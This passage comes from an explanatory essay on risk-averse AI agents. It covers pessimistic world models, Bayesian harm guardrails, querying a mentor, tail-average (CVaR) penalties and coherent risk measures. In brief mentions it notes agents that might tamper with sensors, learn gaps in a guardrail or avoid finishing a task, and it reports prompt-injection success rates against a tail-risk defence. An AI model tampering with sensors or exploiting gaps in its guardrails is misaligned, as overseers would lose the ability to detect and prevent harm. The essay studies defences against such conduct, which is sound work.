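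β may have to be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior of 0.01 and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the true model. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives −4,999, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true model. If that raises w to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

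Suppose that, before the accident with the Windows junctions, the agent and its mentor had only ever deleted ordinary folders. Deleting through a junction would then be unprecedented, so by the theorem a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid it or ask, even if nobody had warned it about junctions. The theorem applies only if the agent's record contains something that distinguishes a junction from an ordinary folder, such as a flag in a directory listing.

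The theorem concerns novelty, which is only loosely related to harm. Every action is unprecedented under some elaborate description, such as deleting this particular file at this particular minute. The agent can act only because the twins for such descriptions are too improbable to be in the plausible set. But a harmful act that the mentor has already performed has a precedent, so the mentor's carelessness would limit the agent's safety.

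The result also rests on strong assumptions. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the mentor's policy must be among its models of the mentor. The true rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The set of models must be rich enough to include the twin, so recognising E cannot take much more computation than the models are allowed. The performance guarantees hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that no bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, can hold in general for a world that contains traps.

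Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximate version of the agent examines every possible sequence of actions and results up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, which gives more than 10²⁷⁶ sequences even if each step has only two actions and two possible results. Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a model for practical approximations, and acknowledge that it is tractable only for very simple sets of world models.

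### Cautious bounds on the probability of harm

A designer can also use pessimism to veto another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate on the committee cannot be lower than the correct member's, even if that member is in the minority and would lose a vote.

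Real theories are not equally credible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to include. It ranks the theories by probability and admits a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. A smaller α admits more theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate among the admitted theories never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds even if the agent's own behaviour changes what it observes.

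Suppose the directory on the server does lead to live data, and the guardrail gave that theory a prior of 0.001. A 95% guarantee requires a δ of 0.05 and an α below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. With α that low, the committee includes the live-data theory, the estimated probability of harm is 1, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. If α is 0.01, the committee excludes the theory, the estimate is 0, and the deletion goes ahead. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no committee. It multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. In this example the bound is 0.001 / 0.00005 = 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

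Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent earns more from better arms, but the machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, the committee rejected few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. As α approached 0 it rejected almost everything, which left few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over all theories, sometimes a little worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better. This is weak support for preferring the worst case to the average, but explosions were common in this game, and the argument for pessimism is strongest when disasters are rare.

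A veto on single actions also lets a lot of risk accumulate over an episode. A guardrail with access to the true theory, which rejected any action with more than a 10% chance of causing an explosion, still let many episodes end in one. If every action carried a 10% risk, 93% of the 25-step episodes would end in an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the guardrail can stop an agent from tampering with its sensors. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts what the sensors will *record* as harm. No evidence can separate the two while the sensors work, so both stay in the set of plausible theories if α is small enough. If the first theory counts interference with the sensors as harmful, the guardrail will block the first attempt at it. They list unsolved problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to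 stop the agent from learning the gaps in the guardrail's estimates.

Later work in the same programme has moved away from relying on the single most alarming theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a probability distribution over competing explanations to avoid becoming overconfident in one of them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify a guardrail for such a system that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding it. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm averaged over theories.

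Because the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, a disaster that is equally likely either way does not block every answer. But log-odds measure relative changes. With a threshold of 1 (in natural logarithms), the guardrail would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, a log-odds rise of 2.3, but release one that raises it from 30% to 50%, a rise of 0.85. A lower threshold would catch the second answer but be even stricter with tiny risks. The main theorem of the 2026 paper instead concerns the chance that training produces a predictor with dangerous goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not settle whether the system has enough data to recognise the relevant hazards.

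### Asking a person instead

A pessimistic agent gives up a great deal whenever the worst plausible model is false, and one answer from a person can often show whether it is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent either keeps asking its mentor for ever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. This guarantee covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends it to high reward.

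People will answer only so many questions, so the agent also has to choose which to ask. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it may not change, and those it is unsure about. Until it is told it may change them, the agent leaves the uncertain features alone. It may ask one question, covering at most k of them.

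In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes all require opening a door and either moving one of two boxes, which may hold something fragile, or walking around them. The robot would not choose any route involving a third box or another door, whatever its owner permitted, so it need not ask about them. Ruling out such irrelevant objects can by itself remove many questions.

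For each remaining question, the robot works out how much less it could achieve after asking that question than after asking the best alternative, under every possible set of permissions. The largest shortfall is the question's maximum regret, and the robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the agent on the server may archive freely but needs permission to delete the directory or wipe the machine, and can ask about only one. This scheme has no penalty, so the agent compares only task values. If it asks about the directory, the worst case is that only wiping was allowed. It then archives for a value of 10 when wiping would have given 13, a regret of 3. If it asks about wiping, the worst case is that only deletion was allowed, and the regret is 12 − 10 = 2. So it asks about wiping. This is a poor use of the question if the owner would almost certainly refuse, but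 the rule doesn't take into account how likely each answer is.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found the question with the smallest maximum regret, and was much faster than an exhaustive search. Its advantage over a simpler heuristic, which adds features to the question one at a time, was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. It also beat the heuristic on *average* regret, unless the owner was nearly certain to say yes or to say no. The sequel, Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deals with an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

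Minimising maximum regret also gives the agent a reason to check, which the pessimist lacks. If the agent archives without looking and the directory turns out to be a cache, it loses 12 − 8 = 4. If it looks first, it loses only the reward it gives up by looking, whatever it finds. It will therefore give up as much as 4 to check. Some experimental evidence supports using regret when the agent is unsure what people want, a kind of doubt that Inverse Reward Design handles with worst-case planning. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), minimax-regret policies did much better than worst-case policies while the system was still asking about the user's preferences. However, the comparison measured regret under the user's true preferences, which favours the regret rule, and the worst-case policies took much less time to compute.

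### Doubt about who is affected

An agent may know exactly what its action will do and still be unsure who will be affected. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a set of value functions that each rate the state it leaves the world in. These functions may represent different people's values or different guesses about one person's values. When the agent finishes, it adds a multiple of their combined rating to its own reward.

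In their illustration, agents in a small grid world play with a doll one after another, and an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. The first agent decides where to leave the doll for the others, who enter at different places. If it maximises their average value, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest value among them, it reduces the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under a third rule, which counts losses compared with the starting state but gives no credit for gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

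How much the two rules differ depends on the map. Suppose five players are equally likely to come next and enter a corridor at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. Under the average rule, the agent leaves the doll at 2, which is an average of 3.2 steps away and at most 12. Under the worst-case rule, it leaves the doll at 7, which is an average of 5.8 steps away and at most 7. The choice between the rules is about fairness as much as risk.

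The worst case in *Be Considerate* covers every value function with a probability above 0, so it has a version of the literal worst case's first failure. If we add a sixth player at position 100 with a probability of one in a trillion, the agent leaves the doll at 50, an average of 46 steps from the five real candidates. A plausible set of value functions would help here too, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address where a realistic set would come from. They also warn that an agent that is penalised for its effects on others only when it finishes may have an incentive never to finish.

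### How pessimistic to be

Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, objects that there is no principled way to set β. With β near 0 the agent relies on its favoured model and pursues its goal without restraint, and with β near 1 it hardly acts. The best setting lies between these extremes and may change with the situation. To find it, the designer would need a full account of what people value, which the cautious agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

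A small change to the server example shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.997 to an ordinary model in which everything goes well, 0.002 to a theory that archiving corrupts 1,000 hours of work, and 0.001 to the theory that the directory leads to live data. If β is below 0.999, the plausible set excludes the live-data theory and the agent deletes. At 0.999 or above, the set includes both alarming theories and the agent does nothing. No value of β leads it to archive, because models enter the set in order of probability and the false theory about archiving enters before the live-data theory.

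The theorems partly address this, since they relate β or α to a stated chance of failure. A designer who wants a 99% guarantee can calculate the setting required. But the calculation needs the prior probability of the true model, which nobody knows, and the resulting setting tends to be so close to complete pessimism that the agent would be of little use alone.

A more practical reply is to err on the side of pessimism and let a mentor handle the extra questions. In the example above, an agent with a mentor and β at 0.9995 would ask whether the archive tool is reliable, and then archive. Extra questions would take some of the mentor's time, but too little pessimism could lead to 1,000 hours of repairs. The designer can then lower β until the number of questions is tolerable, which requires no theory of value. This works as long as the mentor is competent, available and reads the questions.

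### When the true model is missing

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and for the committee both assume that the agent's list of theories includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable model, but nobody can build the resulting agent. A practical agent has a short list, and Bengio and colleagues note that, when observations are independent and repeated, it will come to favour whichever theories on that list predict the data best. Those theories may predict everyday events very well but be entirely wrong about a rare one.

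One reply is to describe the set by limits instead of listing its members. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent on this principle. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose world is too complex for any of their models. It uses ordinary probabilities where the agent has grounds for them and the worst case where it has none. In one test, the agent chose between two gambling arms. It knew only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities might change at every step. It always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. This guarantee depends only on the limits being correct, so the agent does not need a correct model of how the probabilities change.

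A second test measured how much reward the infra-Bayesian agent loses by being pessimistic. One arm paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes gave a loss of 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky and an ordinary Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, it suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, against 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct belief, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, its typical regret was 0.4 points, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing that arm 99 times. The Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 1.5% of these runs, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none.

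This test shows that penalising the worst case protects an agent from a wrong probability. It does not show that the penalty also protects against a missing model, because the agent's hypotheses included the risky world throughout. In the first test, the limits on damage were correct by construction. If an agent wrongly assumed that deletion could cause at most 10 hours of damage, penalising the worst case would not make it safer.

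*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) takes a different approach for agents without a mentor. The agent can abstain, and it acts only when its situation looks familiar enough. It needs to notice when it has left its own experience, but it doesn't need to imagine the disaster. Plaut proves that the agent has to be cautious from the first round, since an agent that always explores in that round can have infinite expected regret. The hard part is then measuring familiarity. A junction that looks like a folder would pass as familiar unless the measure included a detail that distinguishes the two.

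### When inaction is dangerous

Abstaining is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. A pessimistic agent that measures impact against inaction assigns no penalty to doing nothing, even if, in one plausible model, the full disk destroys other people's work overnight. In the test with the exploding gambling machine, inaction was harmless by design, because an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every action.

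Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this blind spot because it judges doing nothing, like any other action, by the worst plausible model. Suppose the plausible set includes a model in which the full disk causes 400 hours of repairs. If actions are scored by the total damage that follows, doing nothing scores −400 and archiving scores 8, so the agent archives. The 2026 guardrail can also account for dangerous inaction in principle. If withholding an answer is likely to cause harm, releasing it raises the log-odds by less, or lowers them.

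Removing the special status of inaction is not enough when both acting and doing nothing could plausibly lead to disaster. Suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar program rewriting files at high speed. It would lose 1,000 hours by stopping the program if it is a backup job, and the same amount by leaving it alone if it is an attack. If both models are in the plausible set, the two choices have the same worst case, so the agent is indifferent between them even if it is 99% sure that the program is an attack. The penalties cancel, as they did with the one-in-a-trillion bug, but here both models are plausible enough to matter.

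The average is the better guide here, because the expected loss is 10 hours if the agent stops the program and 990 if it doesn't. An agent could use the worst case to rule options out and the average to choose when the worst cases are equal, or it could ask for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands over to its mentor if every available plan has a worst-case value of 0, but this rule doesn't cover dilemmas in which the worst cases are equal and above 0. The mentor also has to answer before the program has finished with the files.

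## Penalising the average of the worst outcomes, or limiting their probability

A tail average is the average impact over the worst fraction q of outcomes. In finance it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 deletions destroy live data, each with an impact of 1,000 hours, and the rest are harmless. If q is 0.01, the tail average covers the worst 1,000 deletions, which are the 100 destructive ones and 900 harmless ones. Their average impact is 100 hours.

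When q is 1, the tail average covers every outcome, so it equals the expected impact of 1 hour. When q is 0.001 or below, it covers only disasters and equals the worst case of 1,000 hours. For q between these values, the tail average is 0.001 × 1,000 / q = 1/q hours.

| q | Penalty for deleting (hours) | Score for deleting | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | Delete |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Delete |
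| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | Delete or archive |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | Archive |
| 0.01 | 100 | −88 | Archive |
| 0.001 or less | 1,000 | −988 | Archive |

Archiving is certain to have an impact of 2 hours, so it scores 8 whatever q is, and the agent switches to archiving when q falls below 0.25. These scores assume a λ of 1. With q at 0.01, the agent archives for any λ between about 0.06 and 5, the same range as under a worst-case penalty. With q above about 0.42, no λ makes it archive.

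Unlike the worst case, the tail average depends on how likely the outcomes are. If the chance of deleting live data were one in a million, the tail average at a q of 0.01 would be only 0.1 hours, and the agent would delete. It archives only if the chance is above one in 25,000. The one-in-a-trillion storage bug that made a literal worst-case penalty useless has little effect on the tail average, since a million hours at that probability adds only a ten-thousandth of an hour.

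Vast, far-fetched disasters are still a problem for the tail average. The theory of global collapse, which added 1,000 hours to the archive's expected impact, adds 100,000 hours to its tail average when q is 0.01. A designer who uses a tail average therefore still needs to cap the impact scale.

### What q means for an agent with unreliable probabilities

The tail average can also be defined through an imaginary adversary who alters the agent's probabilities. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/q, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. The tail average is the highest expected impact the adversary can produce:

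tail average = max over p′ of Σ p′ᵢxᵢ, where p′ᵢ ≤ pᵢ/q and Σ p′ᵢ = 1

This is called the dual form. With q at 0.01, the adversary can multiply an outcome's probability by up to 100. The probability of disaster rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and the probability of no damage falls from 0.999 to 0.9. The expected impact is then 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, as before. The archive has only one possible outcome, so the adversary can't change its penalty.

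*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows that this equivalence extends to agents that make a series of decisions. The tail average of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. A designer can therefore choose q by asking how far the agent might underestimate the probability of a disaster. If its estimates could be too low by a factor of 100, q should be 0.01. If they are reliable to within a factor of 3, q can be 1/3, in which case the agent deletes.

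A small q does not help an agent that has never considered that a folder might be a junction, because multiplying a probability of 0 by 100 still gives 0.

The adversary also treats every source of uncertainty alike. If the agent first merges its models into one distribution, the tail average at a q of 0.01 is 100 hours for all three sets of beliefs, even though their plausible-model penalties ranged from 0 to 1,000 hours.

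### Quantiles and chance limits

A quantile looks similar to a tail average but can miss the disaster. The 99% quantile, which banks call value at risk, is the smallest number of hours that the impact exceeds with a probability of at most 1%. Deletion does no damage 99.9% of the time, so its 99% quantile is 0 and it scores 12. It would still score 12 if the disaster took a million hours to repair. At any level above 99.9%, the quantile is 1,000, so a designer has to know roughly how rare the disaster is before choosing the level.

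Majumdar and Pavone (2017) report in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk, a quantile of losses, with the tail average in its guidelines on market risk. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025), which studies how to combine several AI agents into a low-risk chain, considers both measures and notes that the tail average is more sensitive to the distribution of the largest losses.

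A chance limit forbids any action that has more than a set probability of exceeding a set impact. Suppose the impact is set at 10 hours. If the probability is set at 1%, the limit rules out reinstalling but allows deletion, which exceeds 10 hours only 0.1% of the time. If the agent penalises the expected impact of the remaining options, it deletes. If the probability is set at 0.01%, the limit rules out deletion too, and the agent archives.

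A chance limit is easy to explain, and it applies however much the agent would gain on the task by breaking it. But it ignores how far an impact exceeds the threshold. If the limit is 0.01%, the agent may take a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a million hours of damage. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance limits suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but unsuitable where the size of the damage varies.

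A ceiling on the tail average limits both the probability and the size of bad outcomes. If the worst 1% of outcomes average no more than 10 hours, the probability of exceeding 10 hours must be below 1%. This 10-hour ceiling also rules out deletion, which has a tail average of 100 hours, and the million-hour gamble, which has one of 5,000 hours.

To be 95% confident that an action meets the 0.01% limit, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without an accident.

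Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim to train language models that are no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of safety cost, so they don't have to choose a single threshold. On the server, the archive could be the reference, and deletion would fail because it has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 2 hours and the archive has none. Applied strictly, this test is as severe as the literal worst case, since deletion would fail even if its chance of exceeding 2 hours were one in a trillion.

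### Deciding which impacts are large

The 10-hour threshold was arbitrary. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a way to put such thresholds on a common scale, using two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is the value people can expect if they don't deploy the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

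They illustrate the two values with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and will keep improving it if no AI joins the game, which gives the baseline value. A world of randomly chosen blocks would have roughly the orthogonal value. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At an η of 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of human activity. A robot that breaks a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny η. Marklund and colleagues don't use the worst possible world as a reference because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and they are concerned with agents whose goals have little to do with human ones. A malicious Minecraft player, for example, might build the one city its owner detests, which would be worse than random blocks.

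Suppose it would take 20,000 hours to recreate everything on the server. Leaving the server alone has an impact of 0, and filling the disk with random data has an impact of 20,000. Losing 1,000 hours then corresponds to an η of 0.05, and the 10-hour threshold to an η of 0.0005. A designer who wants the chance limit to cover only serious accidents might choose an η of 0.02, or 400 hours, and leave smaller harms to the ordinary penalty. With a level of 0.01%, this limit rules out deletion. It allows reinstalling, whose impact never exceeds 50 hours, but the penalty on expected impact deters the agent from reinstalling, so the agent archives instead.

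This use of η departs from the original definition, which applies to the *expected* value of deploying an agent, not to single outcomes. Deletion has an expected impact of 1 hour, or an η of 0.00005, so the original definition would miss the disaster for the same reason as a penalty on the average. The designer still has to choose η, and V⊥ may be hard to estimate for an agent that can affect much more than one server.

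### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For uncertain impacts X and Y and an aggregation rule ρ, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: a certain extra impact of c adds exactly c to the penalty, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
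- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every possible impact by b ≥ 0 multiplies the penalty by b, so ρ(bX) = bρ(X).
- Subadditivity: the penalty for two impacts together is no larger than the sum of their separate penalties, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties by imagining an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage. For the server, the deposit could be staff hours kept free for repairs. Subadditivity then means that two jobs sharing a reserve never need more hours than their two separate reserves combined.

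The rules discussed so far have these properties:

| Aggregation rule | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tail average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst model in a fixed set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus variance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mean plus standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
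| Quantile | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average squared impact | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent that penalises a quantile of the loss can miss risk if it scores its actions one at a time. Suppose deleting each of two directories has an independent 0.6% chance of causing a 1,000-hour loss. The 99% quantile is 0 for each deletion, but the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.2%, so the quantile for deleting both is 1,000 hours.

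Using the worst model in a fixed set passes all four tests. Artzner and colleagues show that every coherent measure is the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For the tail average, this is the set of distributions available to the adversary.

Monotonicity is hard to dispute, since a rule that violates it can reward an agent for disabling a backup. The case for homogeneity is weaker, because homogeneity rules out counting a 1,000-hour loss as more than 500 times as bad as a 2-hour one, which is the purpose of squaring the hours. Majumdar and Pavone defend homogeneity by assuming that costs are in money, so multiplying them by the same number only changes the unit. They also warn that designers who put caution into the cost function can end up with irrational robots. Subadditivity is also doubtful if two simultaneous accidents would overwhelm the people who have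 to repair the damage.

They also require that risks that always rise and fall together get no discount for being combined, and that impacts with the same probability distribution get the same penalty. The expected impact, the worst case and the tail average meet both requirements. Using the worst plausible model does not meet the second, because the penalty then depends on whether the risk comes from chance or from doubt about the model. This is a fault only if the designer wants the agent to treat chance and doubt alike.

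### Training on a tail average

An agent that learns by trial and error has a practical difficulty with the tail average. It has to know which outcomes belong to the worst fraction q, and these change whenever its behaviour changes. A formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000 finds the cut-off and the average together:

tail average = min over t of ( t + (1/q) × E[max(I − t, 0)] )

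Here t is a trial cut-off, and max(I − t, 0) is how far the impact I exceeds t. For deletion with q = 0.01, a cut-off of 0 gives 0 + 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100, and a cut-off of 10 gives 10 + 100 × 0.001 × 990 = 109. No cut-off gives less than 100, so the tail average is 100.

Training alternates between adjusting t and adjusting the agent's behaviour. The agent acts many times, and the training program raises t if more than a fraction q of the impacts exceeded it, or lowers t if fewer did. The program then changes the agent's behaviour to reduce the excesses above t, each multiplied by 1/q. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models, with low rewards in place of high impacts, and uses a separate network to predict the cut-off for each prompt.

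*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) describes tail averages as a fairly new subject in reinforcement learning, and gives gradient methods that settle on a policy no small change can improve. Chow and colleagues instead compute an approximately optimal plan from a known model of the environment, and analyse how quickly their method converges.

Training on a tail average needs many samples because most samples contain little information about the tail. With q at 0.01, about 99 of every 100 trials fall below the cut-off and help only to locate it. If 1,000 trial deletions include no disaster, the estimated tail average is 0 at every q, just as the estimated average was. If they include exactly one, the estimate with q at 0.01 is 100, which is enough to make the agent archive.

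Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extrapolate from the large losses the agent has seen, using extreme value theory, which models how far losses go beyond a high threshold. They test the approach first on a problem with a known solution and then on a financial agent that has to hedge against rare, extreme market movements. It makes sense for markets, where falls come in many sizes and moderate ones help to estimate larger ones. It would not help on the server, because deletion loses either nothing or 1,000 hours, which leaves no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

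Testers can also look for bad outcomes deliberately. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a sampler to produce low-reward outputs more often, since ordinary samples may provide very little to learn from. On the server, a tester could build a test set in which half the directories lead to live data, so a hundred trials would produce about 50 disasters. The tester would weight each disaster by 0.002 when estimating the tail average, because such directories are 500 times as common in the test set as in ordinary use. However, building this test set requires someone to know in advance what a dangerous directory looks like.

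### Experiments on safety costs

No published experiment appears to apply a tail average to an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues cite Chow and colleagues' paper, but their own penalty uses the ordinary average. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other safety failures, such as entering a hazard or producing a harmful answer. These experiments cover roughly the worst 5% to 20% of outcomes, which are far more common than the accident on the server.

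Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested simulated robots that navigate among hazards or run under a speed limit. Each violation incurs a cost, with a budget of 25 per episode. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst. On three navigation tasks, agents trained with five standard algorithms that limit average cost had averages of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget in their ten worst episodes. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. One algorithm met the budget, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

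Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches on the navigation tasks, including two that used tail estimates during training. On the task they studied most closely, tightening the constraints did not bring the tail average within the budget at any tested setting. As the penalties grew, the agents almost stopped doing the task, but their tail averages stayed above about 130.

The running tasks went much better. An agent that penalised the worst quarter of its predicted costs kept its tail average within the budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. But a version that penalised the *average* predicted cost also stayed within the budget on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it, so the tail penalty was not essential on those two.

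They suggest that the tail can be controlled when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in the running tasks but made up only 7% of the total in one navigation task. All the successes were in running and all the failures in navigation, so another difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Still, the suggestion fits the server example, where a small q works because the agent can archive. Without that option, a small q would only make the agent do nothing.

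*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a tail criterion to language-model agents that attackers try to mislead. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action and assigns each a safety cost. It then averages the worst of these costs, giving more weight to the highest. If this weighted average exceeds what remains of a safety budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated rejections, it stops with a safe default response.

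They also tested versions of the system with one part changed. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four language models. A direct attack puts the malicious instruction in the user's request, while an indirect attack puts it in material the agent reads while working.

| Version | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| Ordinary average in place of the tail | 78.9% | 46.8% |
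| One sample in place of several | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Full system | 45.2% | 29.7% |

The full system completed about as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agents. When the ordinary average replaced the tail average, the defence achieved almost nothing. Part of this difference may come from the budget. An ordinary average is never higher than a tail average, so the same budget would allow more actions. A fairer test would tune the budget separately for each version.

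The result also doesn't show that sampling would catch a rare accident. If the system sampled 20 outcomes of deleting the directory, there would be only about a 2% chance that they included a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

Liu and colleagues found that training on the tail can improve results both in the tail and across a wider range of outcomes. They trained small language models to avoid harmful answers, using different values of q, and scored the answers so that higher numbers meant less harm. On the worst 20% of answers, a model trained with a q of 0.1 scored 8.48, and one trained with a q of 0.9 scored 5.57. On the worst 80%, the scores were much closer, at 9.14 and 8.74.

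On a task that asked for positive film reviews, the model trained with a q of 0.1 did better on the worst 20% of reviews (0.66 against 0.29) but worse on the worst 80% (0.79 against 0.89). These differences are uncertain because the scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes q as an input, so that a user can change q without retraining. It performed nearly as well as models trained for one particular q, even at values it had not seen in training. Describing the desired level of caution in the prompt worked much less well. On the worst 20% of answers in the harm test, an untrained model with such a prompt scored 0.98, while the model trained to adjust to q scored 8.54.

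## Adding up risk over many actions and many agents

The designer also has to decide whether the aggregation rule applies to each action separately, to a whole plan, or to everything that all copies of an agent do together. In the example so far, the agent frees disk space once. Suppose it now does so on 1,000 servers, with the same options on each and λ still at 1.

### A thousand independent deletions

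If the agent archives every time, other people lose 2,000 hours for certain. If it deletes every time and accidents are independent, they lose 1,000 hours on average. There is a 63% chance of at least one disaster, but each disaster takes 1,000 hours to repair, so deleting loses more time than archiving only if there are three or more, which happens about 8% of the time. Deleting also earns 2,000 more in task value, so its total score is lower than archiving's only if there are five or more disasters, which happens about 0.4% of the time.

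Penalising the expected impact works best in this case, because the harms are independent, people can repair them, and the hours simply add up. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a similar condition in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

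Applying a tail average to each deletion separately is far too cautious here. With q at 0.01, each deletion has a penalty of 100 hours. That adds up to 100,000 hours for the whole run, the harm from a hundred disasters. The tail average of the *total* is about 4,430 hours. The agent still archives, but narrowly, since archiving scores 8,000 and deleting about 7,570. With 10,000 servers it would delete, because the average harm per deletion varies less over more deletions.

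### One mistake in a thousand copies

Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of the agent work at the same time and share one belief about a folder that exists on every server. The folder has a 0.999 probability of being a cache everywhere and a 0.001 probability of leading to live data everywhere. If every copy deletes it, the expected repair time is still 1,000 hours. The chance of any disaster falls from 63% to 0.1%, but that disaster would take a million hours to repair.

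A penalty on expected impact gives both cases the same score, so the copies delete. The tail average of the total rises from 4,430 to 100,000 hours, so under a penalty on that average, archiving scores much better than deleting and the copies archive.

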